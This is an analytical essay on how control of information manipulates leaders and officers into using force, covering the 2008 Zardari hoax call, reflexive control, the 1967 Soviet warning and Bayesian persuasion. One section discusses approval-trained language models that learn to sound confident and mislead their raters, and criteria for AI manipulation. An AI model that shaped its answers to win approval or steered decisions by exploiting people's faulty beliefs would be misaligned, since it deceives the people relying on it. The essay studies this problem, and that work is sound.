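# Manipulating people into using force: how control of information leads leaders, officers and individuals to choose violence, and what this means for the debate on autonomous weapons

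## How a decision to use force is made and who can influence it

People who order or commit violence mostly act on information that others have gathered for them. A president hears a briefing, an officer approves a target from a file, and a soldier fires at a house because his commander has told him who is inside. Whoever controls that information can lead them to choose violence, even though the decision is formally theirs. Rulers, spies and broadcasters did this long before computers, and targeting software and conversational AI have added new ways to do it. This matters for the debate on autonomous weapons because a human kept in control of each decision to attack, as is commonly proposed, may be acting on a lie.

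### The telephone call of November 2008

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked hotels, a railway station and other places in Mumbai. The siege lasted until 29 November, and 175 people died, including nine of the attackers. Late on the 28th, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story a week later, reported that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attacks. Pakistan, which like India had nuclear weapons, kept its air force on its highest alert for about a day, and fighters with live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. A senior security official spoke of moving tens of thousands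 of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

Mukherjee almost certainly made no such call. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), he said that the only Pakistani leader he had telephoned since the attack was the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was then visiting Delhi. The US Embassy in New Delhi came to the same view in *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a cable that later leaked, although an Indian official had at first told the embassy that the call had taken place. The embassy suspected that the official had seen talking points drafted in case Zardari rang and wrongly inferred that a conversation had taken place.

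The evidence that somebody rang Zardari is also fairly strong. The Indian journalist Karan Thapar recalled in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011) that Zardari complained to him about the threat on 29 November, before the story was public. When Thapar assured him a day later that the caller was an impostor, Zardari did not accept this, because his side had noted the number and it seemed to belong to India's foreign ministry. A diplomat who knew of the exchanges told Reuters that the newspaper's report was true.

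Accounts differ on whether presidential staff checked the call. Dawn's sources said that staff had skipped the usual procedure of noting the caller's number and what he wanted, checking with the foreign ministry and the high commission (the embassy), and only then calling back. Dawn reported the next day that Pakistan's information minister denied this and insisted that staff had verified the call and traced it to an official Indian number. She did not say whether the caller was Mukherjee. The difference matters little here, because staff either made no check or relied on one that an impostor could pass.

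A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited unnamed investigators who named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan over the killing of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. By their account, Sheikh used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card and first rang Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. Indian staff told him the minister would get back to him and began to verify the call, and their enquiry left the Delhi number in Pakistani records. This would explain the caller ID, but the military spokesman did not believe the claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief. The former Indian diplomat Ajay Bisaria, in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*, accepts Sheikh as the caller.

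Condoleezza Rice, who was US secretary of state at the time, gives a different explanation in her memoir. According to NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, she writes that Mukherjee told her Qureshi had misread his stern words on the telephone. That conversation did happen, and Bisaria says Mukherjee was furious and told Qureshi to leave India. A misunderstanding may have added to the alarm, but it cannot explain what Zardari told Thapar. Most likely, a real stern call and a false threatening one came within a day or so of each other, and each made the other easier to believe.

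### From observation to violence

There are usually six steps between an observation and an act of violence: collection, analysis, briefing, authorisation, order and execution. An information system carries out the first three. The term means any arrangement of people, media, databases or software that gathers and selects information and delivers it to a decision-maker. Satellites and a presidential switchboard are both part of such a system.

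The people who decide what to watch and whom to listen to control collection. A collector can check that a signal arrived, and sometimes where it came from, but has to trust that the sender is who he appears to be. Pakistani operators let a hoax call through to Zardari, whose staff could see the number but not who was calling. The Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis*, a history of the American response, records that the same man had tried to reach President Bush through the White House switchboard, where staff found the call suspicious and did not connect it. An impostor who asked for Rice got no further than the State Department's operations centre. But American collection had its own weak point. Officials told the Stimson Center that the government's task forces took their information from CNN for the first two days.

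Analysts then decide what a report means. They can check whether it fits with other reports, but they seldom see the original event and must trust whoever recorded it. An analyst in Islamabad might have asked whether Indian forces were preparing for the attack that the caller had threatened. India's foreign secretary was telling the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. A lack of visible mobilisation would not have settled the matter, since an air strike needs little visible preparation. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that remain uncertain however much data is collected. There also seems to have been little time for analysis, since by Dawn's account, as soon as the call ended, many in the presidency believed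 war was coming.

At the briefing stage, advisers choose which findings reach the leader, in what order and in what words. They can check their summary against the analysis, but they rely on the analysts for the rest. Zardari's case is unusual because he heard the threat himself and became the source for everyone else. Dawn describes a threat of military action if Pakistan did not act against the culprits. According to the Stimson Center, a foreign diplomat told a member of the US National Security Council staff that the caller had warned that India would start a war the following day. The accounts may simply differ, or the threat may have become more severe as people passed it on.

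Authorisation is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that force may be used. The person who authorises can question his advisers, ask for a second source, wait, or contact the other side, but nearly every fact he weighs comes from other people. Pakistan's leaders authorised an alert but no attack, and one official defended the alert to Dawn by saying that "it was not possible to take any chances". American officials feared that Pakistan would strike next, to pre-empt the Indian attack. Rice rightly tried to ask Mukherjee directly, but at first she could not reach him, and she began to wonder, as the Stimson Center quotes her, whether he was avoiding her "because they are preparing for war". He was away from Delhi, campaigning in his constituency, so her attempt to check had produced another false sign of war. When they finally spoke, he denied the threat, but Pakistani officials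 stayed worried, the Stimson Center reports, and on 30 November Zardari was still insisting that the call was no hoax.

Commanders turn an authorisation into an order that specifies units, times and limits. They can confirm that the authorisation came from the proper authority and is lawful on its face, but they usually take the reasons for it on trust. Those who carry out the order can see what is in front of them, which gives them a kind of evidence that nobody higher up has. The pilots over Islamabad could see whether Indian aircraft were coming, but they could not find out whether India had made any threat. If they had met an Indian aircraft near the border that morning, the alert would probably have affected how they interpreted its actions.

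A falsehood that enters at collection therefore gets harder to remove with each step. The alert was a genuine government order, so an officer who checked its authenticity would have found nothing wrong.

### Leaders, officers and individuals

Leaders and legislatures decide on the resort to force, meaning whether a state begins or joins an armed conflict. They rarely make this decision, often have days or weeks to think about it, and can open their own channels, as Rice did. But the evidence is hard to judge because it tends to be secret and to concern another government's intentions. Legislators are usually in a worse position to judge it than ministers, because much of what they see comes from the executive that wants their vote.

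Officers who approve targets work within a war that others have already chosen, and they have the narrower task of judging whether the file on a building or a man is correct. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a Pentagon manual that sets out procedures for identifying and approving targets, and warns that careless work can damage the United States strategically. Careful work takes time, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, its former commander said in remarks carried by ABC 17 News in 2026, during the war with Iran. That is at least one target every minute and a half, though many officers share the work.

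Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates how much such an officer or analyst takes on trust, using an invented case built on technology that armies already use. An analyst is watching a disused community centre when software translates a text from a visitor's phone as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Other software has scored the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score, and the command signs off quickly. No one has lied to the analyst, but he could check very little of what he approved.

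The people who carry out violence may be soldiers or civilians. A soldier under orders can sometimes ask his superiors questions. A civilian who hears on the radio that his neighbours are planning to kill him has no staff to check the claim and no secure line to the other side. A single broadcaster may collect the information, interpret it, report it to him and urge him to attack. But soldiers and civilians may have the advantage over a president of being close enough to see that the supposed enemy is unarmed.

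### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a human who decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in observations published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, lists uses that include helping to decide whom or what to attack, whom to detain and what strategy to follow. The ICRC is concerned that one complex system can merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output, leaving the human able only to approve or reject a finished plan. The people who used to do those analyses could also have objected. The ICRC wants users to have the time and the means to compare the output with another source of information, as a telephone operator does when he rings a ministry back on a number he already had.

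Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses a similar definition and distinguishes two roles for the human. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a formation of tanks, and the weapon may engage only that. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Specialists describe the human as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

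If a human must approve each attack, no attack happens when he does nothing, whereas if he only supervises, the attack goes ahead. A deceiver therefore has to give an approver a reason to say yes, but with a supervisor he only has to make sure that nothing on the screen looks wrong. The human's role is not always clear from the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, marketed it as having an operator on the loop, meaning in a supervising role, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The definitions may also change, since the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review the directive within 90 days.

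Both roles assume that the person can judge what he sees. Zardari had more control than anyone who approves targets, because no software was involved in his decision, he had the authority to refuse, and he could have waited an hour. The caller took none of this away and supplied only the reason for the alert. Every leader depends on others for nearly everything he knows, so that dependence alone cannot make a decision someone else's. It remains unclear how far a decision is still a person's own when someone else controls the information behind it, and whether a rule that reserves the decision for a human protects anyone in that case.

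## What makes an influence manipulation

The decision in November 2008 was still Zardari's. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not undermine a person's autonomy, because a manipulator normally relies on his target to make a choice. Massimo Renzo draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that a manipulator takes a person's ability to act for reasons and uses it for his own ends. Robert Noggle sets out both positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Renzo's position seems closer to what happens when someone deceives a head of government. A leader who believes in a false threat may reason about it carefully, and the deceiver is counting on him to do so.

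### The philosophical accounts

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts his target's reason. Taken literally, "bypass" describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a flashed message makes you buy a drink without thinking. Political advisers almost never influence people this way. If an adviser makes a president feel guilty about soldiers who died last month, the president still deliberates, though the guilt affects how he does so. A looser version of the view counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That would include a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet, even though the fear it arouses fits the danger. Feelings have a proper place in decisions about force too, since a minister who felt nothing on hearing that a strike would kill children would probably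 decide worse.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty state of mind. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. But most people would still call a general manipulative for bringing up the same war plan every morning until the president gives in, even if the general said nothing false and aroused no misplaced emotion.

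Manipulation can be understood as a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion, which makes nagging easier to explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. Pressure can't explain all manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, by dropping a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most supporters of the pressure theory claim only that some manipulation works this way.

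Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle answered in his 2025 book that both make the target commit a mistake, and he restates the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this theory, the mistake in cases of pressure is weakness of will, where the target does what he himself judges to be worse. This probably doesn't cover every case, since a president might sensibly decide to make a small concession in order to be left alone for the morning. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, complains that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees and have no sharp boundary.

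Writing about online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition suits digital platforms, which may hold a lot of information about users who have little idea how the platform selects what they see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines manipulation as influencing a person to achieve a goal without that person's "full awareness or understanding". Taken literally, this second definition would cover nearly every government briefing, since no minister fully understands how his staff prepared it.

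Manipulation can also succeed in the open. Klenk gives an example from the Second World War in *(Online) Manipulation*. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew that this was a trick, but white soldiers could not be sure that the Black soldiers knew, or that other white soldiers trusted them. The distrust grew until the Americans withdrew the Black units. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an act no longer counts as manipulation when the target happens to see through it, even though the manipulator has done exactly the same thing. Separating attempts from successes partly answers this objection, since the impostor who asked for Condoleezza Rice in 2008 still tried to manipulate the State Department, although he failed. But the wartime example still suggests that secrecy is a common technique of manipulation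 rather than a requirement for it.

Klenk proposes instead that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method reveals any reasons for it. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later piece, calls this indifference, because Klenk's earlier word, carelessness, made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. The account describes a certain kind of propagandist very well. It also seems to cover a sergeant who shouts "get down" because shouting works, and Klenk accepts that his category is broad and that much of what it covers is permissible. That is too broad for decisions about force, because armies rely on orders given without reasons.

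### One air strike and several ways to get it approved

Suppose a defence minister has to decide whether to bomb a warehouse across the border, and his adviser wants him to do it. The evidence is a photograph of men unloading long crates at night, an intercepted phone call about a delivery, and a report by an aid worker who went inside last week and saw only irrigation pipes.

If the adviser presents all of this, says that he favours a strike and explains why, he is using rational persuasion, even if the minister then decides wrongly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe this as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The adviser may even show pictures of villagers killed by rockets last year. The pictures are relevant to how much harm rockets would do, and anger at that is appropriate,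 but they are not evidence that the crates contain rockets. If the adviser shows them so that the minister will stop asking what is in the crates, he has begun to manipulate the minister.

Now suppose the adviser says only true things but leaves out the aid worker's report because it would make the minister hesitate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a civilian parallel in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. Every briefing omits something. An omission becomes manipulative when the missing item would have changed the listener's judgement and the speaker dropped it for that reason. The adviser might instead believe that militants paid the aid worker to lie, and leave the report out so that it does not mislead the minister. This is more forgivable but still manipulation, because the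 adviser is relying on the minister's false belief that he has seen all the important evidence. The adviser could have shown him the report and explained why he distrusted it.

If the adviser forges the intercepted call, he is deceiving the minister, and both Akbulut and Carroll and their colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Lying is slightly different, since a lie that the minister does not believe does not influence him. The forgery is still manipulation if the crates turn out to contain rockets. The minister would be right about the rockets, but he would have bombed them because of a document that was no evidence of anything. Renzo's theory allows for this, because on his view a manipulator can get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

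The adviser could instead threaten to have the minister's son killed. That is coercion, which Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, describe as leaving a person only one acceptable option. The minister may still think the warehouse is harmless, and he knows why he signed. Milder threats are harder to classify. The adviser might say that the cabinet will think the minister a coward. If the minister signs because he dreads humiliation, though he himself would call that fear irrelevant, the adviser has exploited an emotion. If he signs because he calmly works out that losing the cabinet's support would do more damage than the strike, he has given in to pressure with his judgement intact.

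A bluff can look like coercion but work as manipulation. The caller who threatened Zardari with military action had no army, so the call changed Zardari's beliefs about Pakistan's options but not the options themselves.

The adviser might also be wrong in good faith. If a tired translator renders "pipes" as "rockets" and the adviser passes this on, the minister forms the same false belief as in the forgery case and bombs the same building, but nobody has manipulated him. The two cases look identical to the minister, yet they require different safeguards. A more careful translator would have corrected the error, whereas catching the forgery requires a source that the adviser does not control.

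Once the minister has decided, he gives an order to an air force commander. A lawful order gives the commander a reason to act that does not depend on the evidence about the crates, because the minister is entitled to decide. Since that reason is real and the commander knows where it comes from, giving the order is not manipulation. But if the adviser forged the call, the commander may end up like the psychiatrist in an example by Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police ask her to. By tricking the officer, the man has manoeuvred the psychiatrist into admitting him. Likewise, a commander who doubts the call but has to obey does what the forger wanted without believing anything false.

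Finally, the adviser could go on the radio and urge people living near the border to burn the warehouse down. That is incitement, which depends on what a speaker urges people to do, whereas manipulation depends on how he gets them to do it. Someone can incite a crowd without manipulating anyone if his statements are true and his hatred is sincere. A manipulator also need not urge violence. The man who rang Zardari, for example, did not ask him to attack India.

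### A leader who wants to be convinced

In these examples the minister had an open mind. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something he was not initially inclined to do. A minister who has wanted to bomb the warehouse for years would not seem to fit that description.

However, a leader who is inclined to use force may not have decided to use it. If a fair file would have stopped the minister, then by trimming the file the adviser exploited the minister's wish to believe, which can distort judgement as badly as ignorance. If the minister would have ordered the strike whatever the file contained, the file did not cause his decision, but the adviser may still have used it to manipulate the cabinet. The minister may even have asked for the aid worker's report to be removed, which would make him one of the manipulators. Telling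 these cases apart requires knowing what the leader would have done with honest information, and the surviving documents may not show that.

### Distortion that nobody intends

An organisation can mislead a leader without any adviser like this one. A field officer writes that the crates "possibly" contain rockets. A clerk enters this in a form that has nowhere to record doubt, and a colleague who has to shorten the summary keeps the most serious items. All three act in good faith, but the minister reads that there are rockets in the warehouse.

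If the doubt was lost by accident, this is an error like the mistranslation. But if senior people in the ministry read alarming summaries and ignore cautious ones, and those who write the alarming ones get promoted, the staff will learn over the years to write alarming summaries, perhaps without noticing. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate others without being aware that he intends to, if he aims to get his way and is reckless about how. That may describe some of the staff, but it does not describe all of them, and the minister's view of the world can be badly distorted even if none of them is reckless.

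### Software trained to win approval

The same thing can happen in software. Suppose the ministry has a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarise the evidence. Developers commonly train such models on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. The raters cannot check every claim, so they may rate a confident-sounding answer above one that is accurate but hesitant. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. If so, a model can mislead people without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

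Carroll and colleagues examine four criteria for deciding whether a system is manipulating people. One is whether the system has an incentive to manipulate, which it does if manipulation increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram, with arrows running from the system's decisions, through what those decisions affect, to the reward. If a path to the reward passes through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. In the ministry's model, the path runs from the answer, through the rater's opinion of it, to the rating. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could produce a manipulative sentence by chance.

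Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. They define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a version based on criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. There is no agreed way to measure intent, because investigators cannot directly read a language model's picture of the world. But without the intent requirement, a system that deceives somebody once while trying out random actions counts as a manipulator, which seems too harsh.

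Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, though they admit it is unclear what exactly a person must be unaware of. For example, an officer may know that software ranks his targets but not know why it ranked one building above another. The Japanese propaganda also suggests that requiring covertness is too strict.

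Harm is hard to judge because it requires comparing the person with how he would have been without the system, and people disagree about which changes are harmful. In decisions about force, the person who suffers is also usually not the one who was manipulated. A minister manipulated into bombing a warehouse full of irrigation pipes may lose nothing and even win the next election, so a definition that requires harm to the manipulated person would exclude his case.

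Some influence through software is deliberate. Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino (2023), in *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?*, write that designers can make users more likely to follow a program's advice by using automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They regard this as a legitimate nudge when it serves the user or society. But a supplier that gets officers to accept recommendations more often without making the recommendations better is exploiting the officers' misplaced trust.

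### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Philosophers give different answers for cases like that of the approval-trained model, where no person intended the effect. Some drop the requirement of intent. Others keep it and conclude that the software only does something resembling manipulation, and still others attribute the manipulation to a careless designer. Lawyers have similar options, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention and the foreseeable effect as possible grounds for attributing intent to a system. These are sensible ways to decide whom to hold accountable, but they are less helpful for deciding whether the minister's judgement was compromised, which can happen even if no one is to blame.

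A more useful question is why the misleading influence exists. The forger chose his forgery because he expected the minister to believe it. Confident wording became more common in training because raters who could not check the facts rewarded it, and alarming summaries became more common in the ministry because busy officials read them. Each of these influences exists because it exploits a human weakness. The mistranslation exists because the translator was tired, and it would exist even if nobody had believed it. On this test, manipulation does not require intent, but it does require a person or a process that selects an influence because of the weakness it exploits. A deceptive sentence that a system produces once at random does not qualify, which removes the case that made Carroll and colleagues reluctant to leave out intent.

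The drawback is that this requires knowing the history of the influence, which companies and armies seldom publish. An investigator could uncover part of this history by experiment, giving the software the same evidence about the warehouse several times and changing only what the reader seems to hope for. If the assessment changed to match the reader's hopes, that would be good evidence that approval had shaped it.

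### A working definition

For decisions about force, manipulation is best defined as influence that gets a person to act by exploiting a fault in their beliefs, emotions or attention, while they still make the choice themselves. The fault can be a false or badly supported belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on something of little relevance. The manipulator may create the fault or exploit an existing one. The influence may be open or hidden, and it need not harm the target. This definition does not settle whether the target is responsible for what they then do.

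The definition does not make manipulation wrong in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which most people would think justified. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Every leader has some false beliefs and every adviser has to simplify, so reasonable people will disagree about whether some briefings are manipulative.

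The definition excludes coercion and pressure that the target thinks through clearly. It also excludes failed attempts at manipulation, although these matter for prevention. Counting attempts is a poor way to estimate successes. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it changed what people believed or did.

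The largest omission is the commander who doubts the evidence but obeys orders anyway. He carries out the forger's plan even though nobody has exploited a fault in his thinking. Most people who use force in a war act on orders, so someone who deceives a single senior leader can direct the actions of thousands of others without manipulating them.

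## How selected information can lead a rational person to choose force

Anyone who wants to steer a leader into using force has to understand how that leader decides. Soviet military theorists began to study this in the early 1960s. Their method, which they called reflexive control, was to feed an opponent information that would lead him to choose, for his own reasons, what they wanted him to choose. Much later, two economists at the University of Chicago worked out how far a person can sway a perfectly rational listener just by deciding what the listener will find out. In their model, the persuader never has to lie, and the listener can know exactly what the persuader is doing.

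### Reflexive control

Vladimir Lefebvre, who worked on the theory in the Soviet Union and later moved to the West, described reflexive control as a process in which one enemy gives the other reasons for making a particular decision. The opponent must make the decision himself, without discovering that anyone wanted him to make it. Timothy Thomas (2004) traces how Russian officers turned this idea into a method of war in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*.

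The deceiver first models how his opponent sees the situation, what he wants and how he makes decisions. Russian writers use "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience that help a commander tell true reports from false ones. The deceiver looks for the weak point in that filter. For example, a commander who distrusts prisoners but believes aerial photographs can be fooled by dummy tanks.

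Dummy tanks change the opponent's picture of the situation. A deceiver can also change the opponent's goals, for instance by threatening a town he must hold, so that he gives up a planned attack to defend it. If the threat is real, this is pressure rather than manipulation. An army might exploit the opponent's way of deciding by holding the same exercise every spring until the other side's staff stop treating it as a warning. The retired general M. D. Ionov, whose articles Thomas summarises, also wanted to alter the time the opponent has to decide, because a hurried commander can easily choose badly.

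Success depends partly on how many steps ahead each side thinks. In a scheme by Colonel S. Leonenko, a general who ignores what the enemy will do has a "degree of reflex" of zero. If he predicts the enemy's behaviour but assumes the enemy is not predicting his, his degree is one. If he takes into account that the enemy is also predicting him, it is two, and so on. A general whose degree is one may plant a false document on an enemy who expects false documents, and so reveal what he wanted to hide.

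Thomas describes a case from Moscow in October 1993, when members of parliament who opposed President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. Police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers seemed to be planning to storm the building. One kept saying that the troops should "get the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and kill him if they had to. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and asked the crowd to capture the television centre, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

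Thomas heard this story from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, and it does not prove that the broadcast influenced the two men, who might have sent the crowd to the television centre anyway. In many examples of reflexive control, the storyteller similarly infers control from the fact that someone did what his opponent wanted. Some Russians even count the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as an example, arguing that the Soviet Union exhausted itself trying to keep up. To show that one side controlled the other, you would need to know what the deceiver predicted, what his target believed and what the target would otherwise have done. Historians know more of this than usual about a false warning that the Soviet Union gave Egypt in 1967, although they still disagree about what the Soviets wanted.

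### The Soviet warning of May 1967

On 13 May 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing about eleven brigades to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. Hassan Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* shows from Egyptian sources that the warning reached President Gamal Abdel Nasser through at least three channels. Anwar Sadat, then the speaker of Egypt's parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow, and the Soviets also gave it to Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. According to the CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), a message from Moscow that day said the attack would come between 17 and 21 May and advised Egypt to stay calm and avoid being drawn into fighting.

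The report of Israeli preparations was false but easy to believe. Israeli aircraft had struck deep inside Syria on 7 April, and on 12 May Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had threatened severe action if Syria did not stop raids across the border. Egypt mobilised on 14 May, sent troops into Sinai and demanded that UN peacekeepers leave. On 22 May Nasser announced that he had closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships, which Israel regarded as an act of aggression. Israel attacked on 5 June and won the war in six days. The CIA found that Israel had not mobilised its reserves until Egypt began its build-up, so the false report had helped to cause Israel's mobilisation.

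Egypt's leaders had good evidence against the report almost at once. Their chief of staff, Muhammad Fawzi, went to Syria on 14 May and reported the next day that there was no sign of Israeli concentrations. United Nations observers found none either. In *The June War* (1992), Richard Parker, who was political counsellor at the US embassy in Cairo during the crisis, quotes Fawzi's recollection that Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, Nasser's military chief, showed no reaction to the news. Fawzi came to believe that the reported Israeli troops were not Amer's main reason for mobilising, and recalled that Amer and Nasser had both wanted an excuse to get rid of the UN force. On that view, the warning gave them an opportunity, and whether it was true hardly mattered to them. Parker finds it equally plausible that they believed the report and were then carried away by the acclaim for their first moves.

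Historians have proposed very different motives for the false Soviet warning. Ginor (2003) argues in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* that the Soviet leadership wanted a war. In her view, it approved the warning so that Egypt would provoke an Israeli first strike, and Soviet forces would then intervene against Israel as the aggressor. Ginor points to naval reinforcements in the Mediterranean before the war and to veterans' memories of preparing for a landing. In April, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had told his East German and Polish counterparts of a coming "decisive blow" to American interests in the Middle East.

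However, Egyptian records from late May show Soviet leaders trying to hold Egypt back. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Egyptian defence minister that "what you achieved is enough", and a senior Soviet diplomat privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war. This advice alone does not refute Ginor, since a plan that relied on Israel striking first would also have required Egypt to hold its fire. But Elbahtimy adds that the Soviets refused some of the weapons Egypt wanted and offered faster deliveries only for July and August, which would be odd if they planned to fight beside Egypt in June. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* also argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war.

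The CIA suspected that the Soviets had a more modest aim, either to deter Israel with an Egyptian promise to defend Syria or to make the Syrians more cautious by leading them to expect an attack. The Soviets had spread a similar false report in October 1966, and about three weeks later Egypt and Syria signed a defence pact, which suited Moscow. In 1990, however, Soviet officials told Parker that the report was in their intelligence system, that nobody had evaluated it properly, and that senior people believed it because it fitted their view of Israel.

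A deliberate plan for war is the least likely of these explanations. The Soviets may have been both careless and eager to tie Egypt to Syria, because officials seldom look hard for faults in a report that is useful to them. They manipulated Nasser only if they knew the report was false; otherwise they misled him by mistake. Either way, they seem not to have foreseen how he would respond, since the CIA judged that the closure of the gulf took them by surprise. A deceiver can prompt the action he wants and still lose control of what follows, because his target has aims of his own.

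Nasser's decisions also depended on his seriously mistaken belief that his army was ready to fight Israel. How much evidence of a threat a leader needs before he acts depends on how much harm he thinks each possible error would do.

### How much evidence a leader needs

Suppose a president has to decide whether to strike a neighbouring country that may be about to attack. Let S be the harm from striking when no attack was coming, and W the harm from waiting when one was, each measured against the right choice in the same situation. Let p be the probability, given everything he knows, that an attack is coming.

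If he strikes, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so his expected cost is (1 − p) × S. If he waits, he is wrong with probability p, so his expected cost is p × W. Striking is better when

p × W > (1 − p) × S,

which rearranges to

p > S / (S + W).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, t. He prefers force to waiting when the probability of a threat is above t. If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If waiting wrongly is three times as bad as striking wrongly, t is 0.25. If it is nine times as bad, t is 0.1, and he will strike even when he thinks the threat is very probably imaginary.

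An adviser can therefore push a president towards force without changing his estimate of the threat. He can exaggerate the damage a surprise attack would do, which raises W, or play down the deaths a mistaken strike would cause, which lowers S. He can also persuade the president that there is no time to learn more. Waiting an hour usually does little harm, because the president can still strike afterwards, but it seems disastrous if he believes that missiles will destroy his air force within the hour. Such fears are sometimes reasonable, because in a nuclear crisis, waiting while an enemy prepares a real attack could do enormous harm.

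### An alarm designed to produce strikes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor just wants convictions. He chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the outcome honestly. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and if he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30%. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. That is 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

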